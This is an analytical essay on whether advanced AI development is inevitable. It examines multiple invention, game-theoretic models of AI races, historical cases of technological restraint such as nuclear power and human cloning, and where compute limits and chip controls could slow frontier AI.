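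Stopping a single laboratory would therefore probably achieve little. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five laboratories each have an independent 50% chance of building a certain system within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and closing one of them lowers it only to 94%. But a rule that cut each laboratory's chance to 5% would lower the chance that any succeeds to 23%. So a treaty could work even if every individual inventor were replaceable.

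Multiple discovery is mostly evidence about what happens when one inventor drops out and others carry on. For example, nobody was trying to stop both Bell and Gray from inventing the telephone. Such cases therefore support only the forecast that advanced AI will arrive if some developers keep working on it. To show that attempts to prevent it would fail, Barnett and colleagues need their separate claim that bans don't hold when a technology has no good substitute.

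### What would count against the argument

Clancy suggests testing convergence by taking the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that didn't circulate outside the Soviet Union and counting how many describe something that mathematicians elsewhere also found. If few did, even important discoveries would depend heavily on who was working where. Studying problems that people recognised as important in advance, including those they never solved, would avoid the bias towards successful inventions. The argument would be weaker if solutions often came generations after they became possible.

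Three developments in AI would count against the argument. One laboratory might make a major advance that well-funded rivals with similar compute couldn't match after many years of trying. Chinese and American developers might develop lasting differences in their basic methods if they stopped sharing research. Someone might also discover a training method that produces a capable language model on the computers of the 1990s, which would mean that such models had been possible for decades before anyone built one.

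## The argument from competition

Multiple invention suggests that one developer can replace another, but it doesn't explain why all of them would keep going when they could agree to stop. The argument from competition is that advanced AI will give its owner a decisive advantage in profit or military power, so a firm or state that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. According to this argument, nobody responsible for a company's survival or a country's security can accept that, so everyone keeps developing AI, including people who wish that everyone would stop.

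Barnett and colleagues apply this argument to countries, predicting that any nation that declines AI "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world". Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge added the argument in 1993, ten years after he first forecast the singularity. They call it the "competition explosion" and think it should be counted with the intelligence explosion among the main supports for such forecasts.

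### How rivalry removes those who decline

The political scientist Allan Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism tries to explain how competition could push whole societies down one technological path. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe said that technology merely opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies competing in AI.

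Suppose several societies learn of a useful technology. Most ignore it, but one adopts it and grows richer or better armed. Its neighbours then feel pressure to copy it, and those that refuse gradually lose land, trade or people. Eventually, most of the surviving societies use the technology, even if most people would have preferred to live without it.

Defeats can be rare because leaders try to foresee them. Dafoe compares this with aircraft design, where engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than learn from crashes. A minister who approves an AI programme after reading about a rival's is responding to competition in the same way. A historian who studied only the minister's office might see ideas and ambitions but miss the outside pressure.

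Dafoe's main example is Japan. By Dafoe's account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan lived without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannon and promised to come back with more. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The Japanese had made a real choice about technology, but it lasted only until a stronger power ended it. Dafoe gives a similar example from Britain, where local electricity systems survived until they became too expensive and the country adopted a national grid.

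Both examples support the mechanism, but they show how slowly it can work. Two hundred years of restraint would be a great success for anyone trying to delay AI. The sea protected Japan, though, and a modern state that declined AI would probably feel the consequences sooner. But Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics.

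Competition also favours only technology that benefits its user. The researcher Katja Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that an AI likely to destroy its makers would be as useless to them as any other machine nobody wants. Someone might build it by mistake, but there would be no deep economic pressure to build it. So competition is a better reason to expect useful, controllable AI to spread than to expect anyone to build a superintelligence they know to be dangerous.

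The mechanism also doesn't require everyone to try to be first. Japan was in trouble in 1853 because it was generations behind, but a firm that is six months behind can often copy the leader or buy what it needs. Racing to be first makes sense only if a small lead in AI can become permanent, for instance because the leader's AI designs its successor faster than rivals can catch up. We can't learn from the history of competition whether that will happen.

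People don't always rush to develop a technology, even when the potential gains are very large. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. This is only weak evidence about AI, since today's developers have already noticed the potential profits.

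### When a race is forced

A simple game with invented numbers shows when competition forces players to race. Two players, such as firms or states, each decide once whether to race towards advanced AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 2. If both race, each gains 5. If one races alone, it gains 10 and the other gets 0. But if either races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p, and each player loses 100 instead of receiving these gains. The expected payoff from racing alone is therefore 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

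| What happens | A player's expected result | With no risk | At p = 5% | At p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both race | 5 − 105p | 5 | −0.25 | −5.5 |
| The player races alone | 10 − 110p | 10 | 4.5 | −1 |
| The player holds back while the other races | −100p | 0 | −5 | −10 |

With no risk, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, and two racers do better than two players who hold back, because AI is useful. Mutual restraint becomes better than mutual racing once p passes about 2.9%, where 5 − 105p falls below 2. At 5%, both players would prefer that nobody raced, but each can still raise its own result from 2 to 4.5 by racing alone. This situation, a prisoner's dilemma, best fits the claim that competition leaves no choice.

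Once the risk p exceeds about 7.3%, 10 − 110p falls below 2, and a player no longer gains by racing while the other holds back. Each player then does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its decision alone. At a risk of 10%, for example, a player who stops while the other keeps racing faces the same danger without the gains, and its result falls from −5.5 to −10.

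Above a risk of 7.3%, the outcome depends on how much each player trusts the other to hold back. At a risk of 8%, a player should hold back only if it thinks there is at least an 85% chance that the other will. The required chance falls to 60% at a risk of 10%, and to 22% at a risk of 20%.

Both players also have to believe in the danger. If one thinks the risk is 1%, it will race whatever the other does, and the other then does better to race too, even if it thinks the risk is 20%. A race that looks forced may therefore result from a disagreement about risk, which better evidence could settle.

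Current politics offers little basis for trust. In October 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that the president had refused despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Days earlier, Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These measures might reduce the risk, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Those terms would give a rival government little reason to expect American restraint.

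Grace argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from limiting AI, then China is in an excellent position to end the race by proposing that both slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, players race however terrible a catastrophe would be, because it would hit everyone and so cancels out of each player's decision. The game above gives a similar result when a rival is already racing, because the danger is the same whether or not the other player joins in. But the danger doesn't cancel out for a player who could keep a truce, since breaking the truce would create it. It may not cancel out even during a race, because a second racer could leave both sides less time for safety. If one racer creates a 10% risk and a second would raise it above about 14%, the second player is better off staying out.

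### Other models of the race

Grace used a similar set of games to question whether AI is an arms race at all. In an ordinary arms race, a player uses one unit to build weapons, and a player with more weapons takes ten units from the other, so each player is always better off building. In Grace's "suicide race", everyone loses ten units if anyone builds, so a player is never better off building, even if they expect the other to build. In a third game, the chance of destruction is 50%. A player who builds alone loses one unit on average, while neither player loses anything if both hold back. If the other player builds, a player loses an average of six units by building and ten by holding back, so each player should again copy the other.

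With Grace's numbers, players should always build if the risk is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with the same pattern. Unsafe development is the only equilibrium when the risk is below about 51.5%, and safe development is the only equilibrium when it is above about 92.1%.

These limits are far higher than 7.3% mainly because the catastrophes are milder. In Grace's game, destruction is no worse than losing the race, and in the experiment's game, unsafe players only lose their winnings. How much risk a player should accept therefore depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat. A government that thinks defeat by a rival is nearly as bad as extinction will race at risks that would stop a government that thinks extinction is a hundred times worse. We can't learn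 from these games which range the real world is in, but they support Grace's view that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety the racers would give up. Each of n teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams also feel some enmity e towards each other. It is 0 if they don't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

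1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. If μ is 1, two bitter enemies face a 50% risk and five face an 80% risk. Extra teams add danger because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and in a larger field it expects to win less often. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the risk down from 50% to zero. Information has a more surprising effect: if the two bitter enemies know their capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

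The model is useful for finding what makes a race more dangerous, but it can't show that a race is unavoidable, because it assumes there is one. Its teams choose only how carefully to race, and one of them always builds the AI.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other and can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and if the danger is high enough, only pacing is an equilibrium. The firms care only about their own profits, and they slow down because a disaster would end those profits for good. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

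Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, since a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the teams choose only once, so knowing about a rival can tempt them to cut corners but can't help them keep a bargain. Real developers make such choices repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is probably the better guide. However, their model has only two firms, and a bargain among ten would be harder to keep.

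Competition may not be the only thing pushing developers to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure into impatience for returns, risks that fall partly on others, and competition for the prize. A company without rivals could still move too fast if its investors were impatient or if other people would bear most of the harm.

### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

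Barnett and colleagues offer a choice between hastening full automation and waiting for others to begin it. This assumes that if any developer stops, another will build much the same system at about the same time. If the other developer builds it later, stopping delays full automation. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI have a bad habit of treating any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all.

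The length of the delay depends on which laboratories stop. Suppose five laboratories would finish the same system in 24, 27, 30, 42 and 60 months. If only the leader stops, the system arrives three months later. If the first three stop together, it arrives 18 months later. The claim that someone else will build the system anyway is therefore nearly true when the leader is deciding alone, but misleading when the first three are deciding together.

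The time rivals take to match each advance gives a rough measure of the delay. DeepSeek took four months to follow OpenAI's o1, and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are now only months behind the best closed ones. These lags probably understate how long rivals would have taken if the leader had never started, because rivals learn from the leader which methods work. But a developer that shut down would also free engineers, chips and customers for its rivals, which would shorten the delay.

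Better evidence would come from studying a major project that a laboratory unexpectedly dropped. Researchers could compare when another laboratory finished similar work with forecasts made before the cancellation, and trace where the staff and money went. They could also check whether rivals take longer to match methods that a developer keeps secret than methods it publishes.

Such delays probably have a limit because, as Bostrom argued, neglected technologies get easier to build. Dafoe similarly argued that as computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to experiment, until any doctoral student might find the missing idea.

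A developer might accept all this and still argue that careful companies should stay in the race so that reckless ones don't win. Grace reports a similar worry from the writer Scott Alexander, who thinks campaigns to slow AI would mostly discourage the most careful companies. Whether this worry justifies racing depends on how much more dangerous the rival is and how much safer AI becomes with time. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's would have a 12% chance. If the company's withdrawal gave the world an extra year, and a year of safety research cut the rival's risk by a quarter, the rival's risk would fall to 9%, and withdrawing would be safer. If the rival's risk started at 20%, it would fall only to 15%, and staying would be safer.

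Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the opponent puts all its effort into speed, is slightly more likely to misuse a successful AI, and gets half the benefit of any safety work the other side does. AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom. The best response in this example is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because a safer victory for the opponent is better than an unsafe victory of one's own. Many people would expect the best response to be racing. Grace says that such models probably aren't very good and that their results change easily with the assumptions. This sensitivity still makes it hard to claim that the case for racing is obvious.

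### How the belief can make itself true

Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI itself creates competitive pressure. Officials and investors who expect AI to transform society will also expect whoever builds such AI first to gain an enormous advantage, so they spend more to be first. AI then advances faster, which seems to confirm their belief. Belief can affect how soon someone builds transformative AI in this way only if the technology is possible.

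People can even race against a rival who isn't seriously competing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that physicists might soon make an extremely powerful bomb and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized. The warning helped lead to the Manhattan Project. But Germany never made a sustained effort to build the bomb, as Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recounts. The Americans' fear was reasonable given what they knew. In the terms of the game, they underestimated the chance of German restraint, and one such mistake is enough to start a race.

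In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how beliefs about AI affect lawmakers, using six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Working alone, Leach grouped passages into common themes, a method called thematic analysis. One of the three main themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the pause that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen."

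Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI. But the hearings are poor evidence that industry witnesses gave him the idea. Blumenthal made the remark at the second hearing, before Dally spoke at the third, and another senator, Cory Booker, had already used the image of the genie at the first. Blumenthal may also have been making a political prediction. He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers, a problem Congress could address.

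Leach counts industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants" in the text, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses and puts only eight of them purely in the technology industry. Yoshua Bengio, one of those with links to both universities and industry, had signed a public letter calling for a pause. The study is better evidence that the idea of inevitability was common at the hearings than that the industry was responsible for it.

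Leach also notices that industry witnesses called AI inevitable while warning that the wrong rules would hold back innovation. Both could be true if American laws slowed American companies but not foreign ones. In that case, the witnesses' argument against regulation depends on what other countries would do. A law that applied only if China adopted a similar one would largely answer that argument.

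### What would weaken the argument

The clearest evidence against the argument would be a leading developer or state that slowed down for several years without losing its position, either because its rivals slowed down too or because they couldn't use the time to overtake it. If every leader that slowed down lost its position to a rival within months, the argument would be much stronger.

There would be evidence against the premise that AI gives a decisive advantage if countries that adopted advanced AI ten years late stayed as rich and secure as their neighbours, or if companies that were usually second earned as much as those that came first. If a developer kept up the same pace after losing its closest competitors, that would suggest that something other than competition had been driving it.

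The models also suggest a way to test whether states are really trapped. If the American and Chinese governments both came to think the risk was high, and each could check what the other was doing, they should find it easier to hold back. If they did, the earlier race would look more like a result of distrust and disagreement about the danger than an unavoidable result of competition.

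## Technologies that were delayed, limited or abandoned

Critics of inevitability list many cases in which people apparently gave up a technology that could have made them richer or more powerful, which would rarely happen if competition left no choice. They use "restraint" to mean a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that could be developed.

### How researchers collected the cases

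Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) draws on the broadest list of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. The list has about 160 candidates, with ratings for how strong the restraint was and how well each case might carry over to AGI. Maas described the list as preliminary and the ratings as subjective.

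The reasons on the list vary widely. The United States gave up several exotic nuclear delivery systems because of their risks and its treaty commitments, while political or bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, seemingly because nobody had noticed the opportunity earlier. Nobody decided to hold the shuttle back, so it doesn't count as restraint, and the number of real cases must be lower than 160.

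AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. The group has investigated only three cases, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

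Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that using geoengineering to limit global warming could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have effectively prevented research into it. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID vaccines might have brought the vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives.

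Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone able to act was really tempted. Pfizer couldn't have collected most of the value of the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved, so its incentive was far smaller than the benefit to society.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports, as one lesson from this period, that rivals are unlikely to think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

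Even so, most countries never built the bomb. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. So 68% of the countries that explored a programme never acquired deliverable weapons, compared with 41% of those that launched one. Maas's statement that states abandoned most programmes includes those they only considered.

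States gave up their nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons. South Africa dismantled its weapons around 1990, as apartheid was ending, and in 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty alone probably can't explain the early record of restraint. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the treaty in those years to "a white picket fence", because it lacked effective verification and several countries with active programmes refused to join. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives more credit to political pressure and to the difficulty of the engineering, which let governments restrict key materials and components.

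The ban on biological weapons is a less certain success. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons. No country openly has a programme today. But the treaty had no means of enforcement, and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed it and secretly continued its programme.

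The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how easily a state can cheat when nobody inspects it. It also fits poorly with the idea that a country must copy its rival or lose, since the United States gave up biological weapons and still came out of the Cold War stronger. A determinist can answer that these weapons were unreliable and that the United States had nuclear weapons instead.

### Human cloning

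After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many people expected a human clone within a few years. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* quotes the physicist Richard Seed, who said in 1998, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001, *Wired* magazine predicted on its cover that someone would clone a human within 12 months. No one is known to have done so.

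President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, and many governments restricted or banned it. Karpf adds that cloning Dolly took 277 attempts, so a secret human project would have needed a team willing to risk their careers by deceiving their university for years. Sandberg thinks the bans held simply because very few people wanted clones. If so, we can learn little from cloning about technologies that many people want.

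People on both sides cite the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. Sandberg sees the case as an example of someone eventually doing whatever is possible. Lovely, writing in The Guardian, sees it as an example of restraint, because the scientist went to prison. Both are right, since the bans didn't prevent the first attempt but have so far kept the practice from becoming common.

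### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Protesters blocked some early plants, but regulation did more to stop the industry. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes how safety rules grew stricter and sometimes changed during construction. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those started in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the case study, isn't sure whether activists planned this or regulators had no reason to keep costs down.

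Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990. Germany decided to close its own after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last in April 2023. Closing half of Germany's plants added about $1.6 billion a year to operating costs, and Heninger cites an estimate that the extra air pollution caused 1,100 early deaths a year. France, with different politics and little oil, gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

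The German case partly answers Korzekwa's doubt about who stood to gain, because the energy companies that lost the fight over nuclear power had a strong financial incentive to win it. *Efficacy of AI activism* reports that a 2010 law extending the lives of German nuclear plants offered them around €73 billion in extra profits.

The restrictions also slowed the technology. Builders usually learn to cut costs as they build more, and Korzekwa argues that nuclear engineers lost much of their chance to do this. Heninger notes that countries building new plants still use designs developed before 1970.

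### Electric cars

Some technologies on Maas's list probably failed on their merits. Electric cars had about the same share of the US market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to the tastes of local buyers, who came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring.

Poor batteries are a more likely explanation. Morrison (2025) describes the electric cabs that appeared in London in 1897, with batteries that workers could swap in minutes using hydraulic lifts. Their owners scrapped them within two years because they were expensive, often broke down and were slower than horse-drawn cabs. Batteries took generations to improve, and the energy they stored for their weight or size rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020.

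Taste may still have mattered, because more demand for electric cars would have given manufacturers more reason to invest in better batteries. But the London cabs shouldn't count as evidence of restraint, because they couldn't keep up with horses and so nobody needed to restrain them.

### The determinist reply

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have restrained some technologies, but argue that restraint works only when people lose little by giving up the technology. A country can do without nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams also produce electricity at a similar price. They call human cloning a genuine counterexample but give it little weight, because cloning would take decades or even centuries to bring a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

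*Is AI Progress Inevitable?* argues that the real test of whether a technology can be held back is one with no good substitute. Nuclear weapons are vastly more powerful than conventional ones, and several countries built them despite international pressure. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government. Those efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

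They conclude from these cases that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it gives its users "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They expect AI to give such advantages because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which two of Mechanize's founders wrote before starting the company, makes a more cautious version of the argument. It cites Britain's failure to keep its machinery at home as one of the closest precedents, but concedes that few technologies have been able to raise output tenfold. With so few examples, history gives little reason to expect that restraint would hold against such a technology, but it can't show that restraint would fail.

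### Testing the reply against the cases

Nuclear power fits the reply well. Germany could burn more coal instead, while France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis. But people can also create substitutes. Drago points out that renewable energy couldn't compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors paid to develop it. A technology that seems irreplaceable today may become easier to give up if people work on an alternative.

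Nuclear weapons partly support the determinist case, because someone did build them and nobody has managed to get rid of them. But they weaken the essay's prediction that any country declining AI will quickly fall far behind, because Japan and Germany became rich and fairly secure without nuclear weapons. A determinist can plausibly reply that American protection was their substitute, but that means some countries had a substitute for a weapon the essay calls irreplaceable.

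Vaccine trials are harder to reconcile with the essay's rule. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a dangerous bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The possible benefit was very large, and patients had no other vaccine to use. The case fits the rule only because the benefit would have gone mostly to patients rather than to a company or state that ignored the ban.

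Strict rules also did not automatically put less careful countries ahead. During the pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some restrictions and approved vaccines before the West did. Heninger writes that these vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

All four of the essay's failed controls were attempts to limit something that already existed. Presses were already printing when monarchs began licensing them, and Britain already had the machines it forbade people to export. Heninger argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because copying requires less skill and the benefits are already clear. The four failures are good evidence that governments would struggle to contain a finished AI model, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't stop developers from building a more advanced one.

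### Judging the advantage beforehand

Drago objects that the substitutes argument can't be proven wrong, because a determinist can always say that a technology's advantage must have been decisive if people built it and small if they gave it up.

This is partly unfair, because some of the judgement doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. In 1997 anyone could see that a cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up, so cloning could hardly give a country a quick advantage. In 1973 anyone could also see that coal could generate electricity.

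But the essay doesn't specify how quick or large an advantage must be, and people at the time often misjudged the advantages. Seed and *Wired* thought demand for cloning would overcome any ban, and American officials expected nuclear power to become the country's main source of electricity. Someone applying the rule in those years could easily have called both technologies unstoppable. Officials considering AI have a similar problem because, as Heninger points out, they can't easily tell a developer's accurate promise from hype.

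### What the records leave out

Restraint is easy to miss because cancelled weapons don't become famous the way dangerous new ones do, and may be recorded only in a footnote or a secret file. In the 1950s the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas thinks that the survey may undercount such cases and that historians tend to assume an unbuilt technology would never have worked.

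Because Maas searched for examples of restraint, the list can't show how often people restrain a tempting technology. A hundred cases would be impressive out of 200 such temptations, but not out of 10,000. Officials may also have dropped many of these projects because they expected them to fail. By Maas's account, genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure explains only "a few cases".

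Restraint can also last a long time without being permanent. In the 1970s biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under safety rules. Heninger writes that most of the evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years, which is useful for thinking about a century but not about a thousand years. Thirty years without a known human clone is weak evidence of a lasting ban, since a ban with a 2% chance of failing each year would have about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years.

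Unofficial rules can also weaken quickly. Scientists long treated geoengineering as taboo, until the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published an influential paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold, although opponents continued to block experiments.

### What made restraint easier

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret. Maas adds that states and firms give up projects more easily when the payoff is distant and uncertain and there is nothing to sell in the meantime. AI has some of these features but lacks others.

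| Feature | Where it helped | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials | Partly. Few firms make the most advanced chips, but many can copy or adapt an open-weight model. |
| Visible facilities | Nuclear power | Partly. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, but a finished model is easy to copy. |
| No profit along the way | Human cloning | No. Developers can sell each new model. |
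| Public aversion | Nuclear power and human cloning | Partly. Opposition is growing, but a great many people use AI. |
| One authority in charge | Cancelled state weapons projects | No. Competing companies and states develop AI. |

Korzekwa points out that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine. To detect AI training, inspectors would therefore need to know how a data centre's chips are being used. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that almost any lasting restraint would also require countries to check on each other.

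Public aversion is the feature most likely to change. In May 2026 City Journal reported furious protests against a planned AI data centre in Utah that would cover 40,000 acres and use more power than Manhattan. In *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, Molnar (2026) cites a public list of resistance to AI as evidence against claims that AI is inevitable. Neither source shows that people dislike AI as strongly as they dislike human cloning, and someone who opposes a nearby data centre may still happily use a chatbot.

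Maas concludes that several features that helped people restrain earlier technologies are missing or weaker for AI, and doesn't think history offers a reliable plan. The most serious problem seems to be that lack of profit isn't holding AI back, because sales of today's models help pay for the next ones. Korzekwa adds that partial success may help less with AI. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so preventing half of them reduces the danger, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

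### What would count against each side

Historians could test the substitutes argument without relying on hindsight by collecting documents from before each decision and asking people who don't know the outcome to rate how quick and large the advantage looked, and whether a good substitute existed. If technologies that offered a quick, large advantage and had no good substitute were given up about as often as the others, that would be strong evidence against the argument. A single clear case would also count against it if several capable states or firms gave up, for decades, a technology they knew would bring them a quick and large advantage they couldn't get any other way.

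The case for restraint would be weaker if archives showed that officials dropped most of the projects on Maas's list because they expected them to fail, or if restraint regularly ended once a technology became cheap or profitable.

Countries that rely on American nuclear protection may provide a test of both views. If they lost confidence in that protection and soon built their own weapons, it would seem that they had held back earlier because they had a substitute. If they instead went decades without nuclear weapons, despite a serious threat and the ability to build them, the determinist would find their restraint much harder to explain.

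## What it would take to stop or slow AI

Developers need advanced chips, large data centres, electricity, money and skilled staff to build a frontier model, so anyone who wants to stop or slow AI has to control at least one of these. A government can limit any of them at home, but rival governments will accept a shared limit only if each can check that the others are keeping to it.

### Where governments could apply pressure

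Chips are the most promising place to start because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. A handful of governments could therefore cut off new supplies to almost anyone, and the United States has restricted sales to China since 2022. This control will probably weaken as China builds up its own manufacturers, and it does not cover the many chips that companies already own.

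Large data centres are easy to find. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, need about 150 megawatts, so inspectors can look for the power lines and cooling equipment. A thousand chips need about 1.5 megawatts, roughly what a large hospital might use. Inspectors could therefore use electricity records to find a frontier project, but could easily miss a small one. Once they find a data centre, they still have to work out what its chips are doing.

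Companies that publish accounts can't easily hide the cost of the largest projects. Small projects are cheap, though. Renting a thousand chips at $2 per chip per hour costs about $1.4 million a month. The expected profits also make governments reluctant to interfere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in January that AI is "such a glittering prize" that people find it very hard to restrain.

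Few people have run a frontier training project, and those who have could refuse to work on another or report a secret one. But AI developers may need fewer of these people in the future. Anthropic announced in June that its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to Semafor.

### Why a compute limit weakens

Most proposals combine these controls into a limit on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. They limit compute because inspectors can count chips and hours, but nobody can reliably measure a model's abilities before it exists.

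The main difficulty with limiting training compute is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less of it. They improve the network's design, choose better data or train a small model on a larger one's answers. A training run within the limit can then produce a model that used to require much more compute. To keep the same abilities out of reach, regulators have to lower the limit, and each reduction brings smaller and more ordinary groups of computers under the rules.

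Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast this happens. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. (Two of them, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, later helped to found Mechanize.)

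Suppose governments limit training compute to prevent a system that would now take 100 times as much compute as the limit allows. If the compute needed to train that system halves every h months, a permitted training run can produce it after h × log₂(100) months, or about 6.6h months.

| Time for the required compute to halve | Time until the limit no longer prevents the system |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 years |
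| 8 months | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 7.8 years |
| 32 months | 17.7 years |

The four-month figure is a guess at what would happen if AI doubled the pace of research. This now seems plausible, because The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The 32-month figure assumes that a ban on research cuts the pace to a quarter. A compute limit alone might therefore gain a few years, while one that also slowed research could gain a decade or more.

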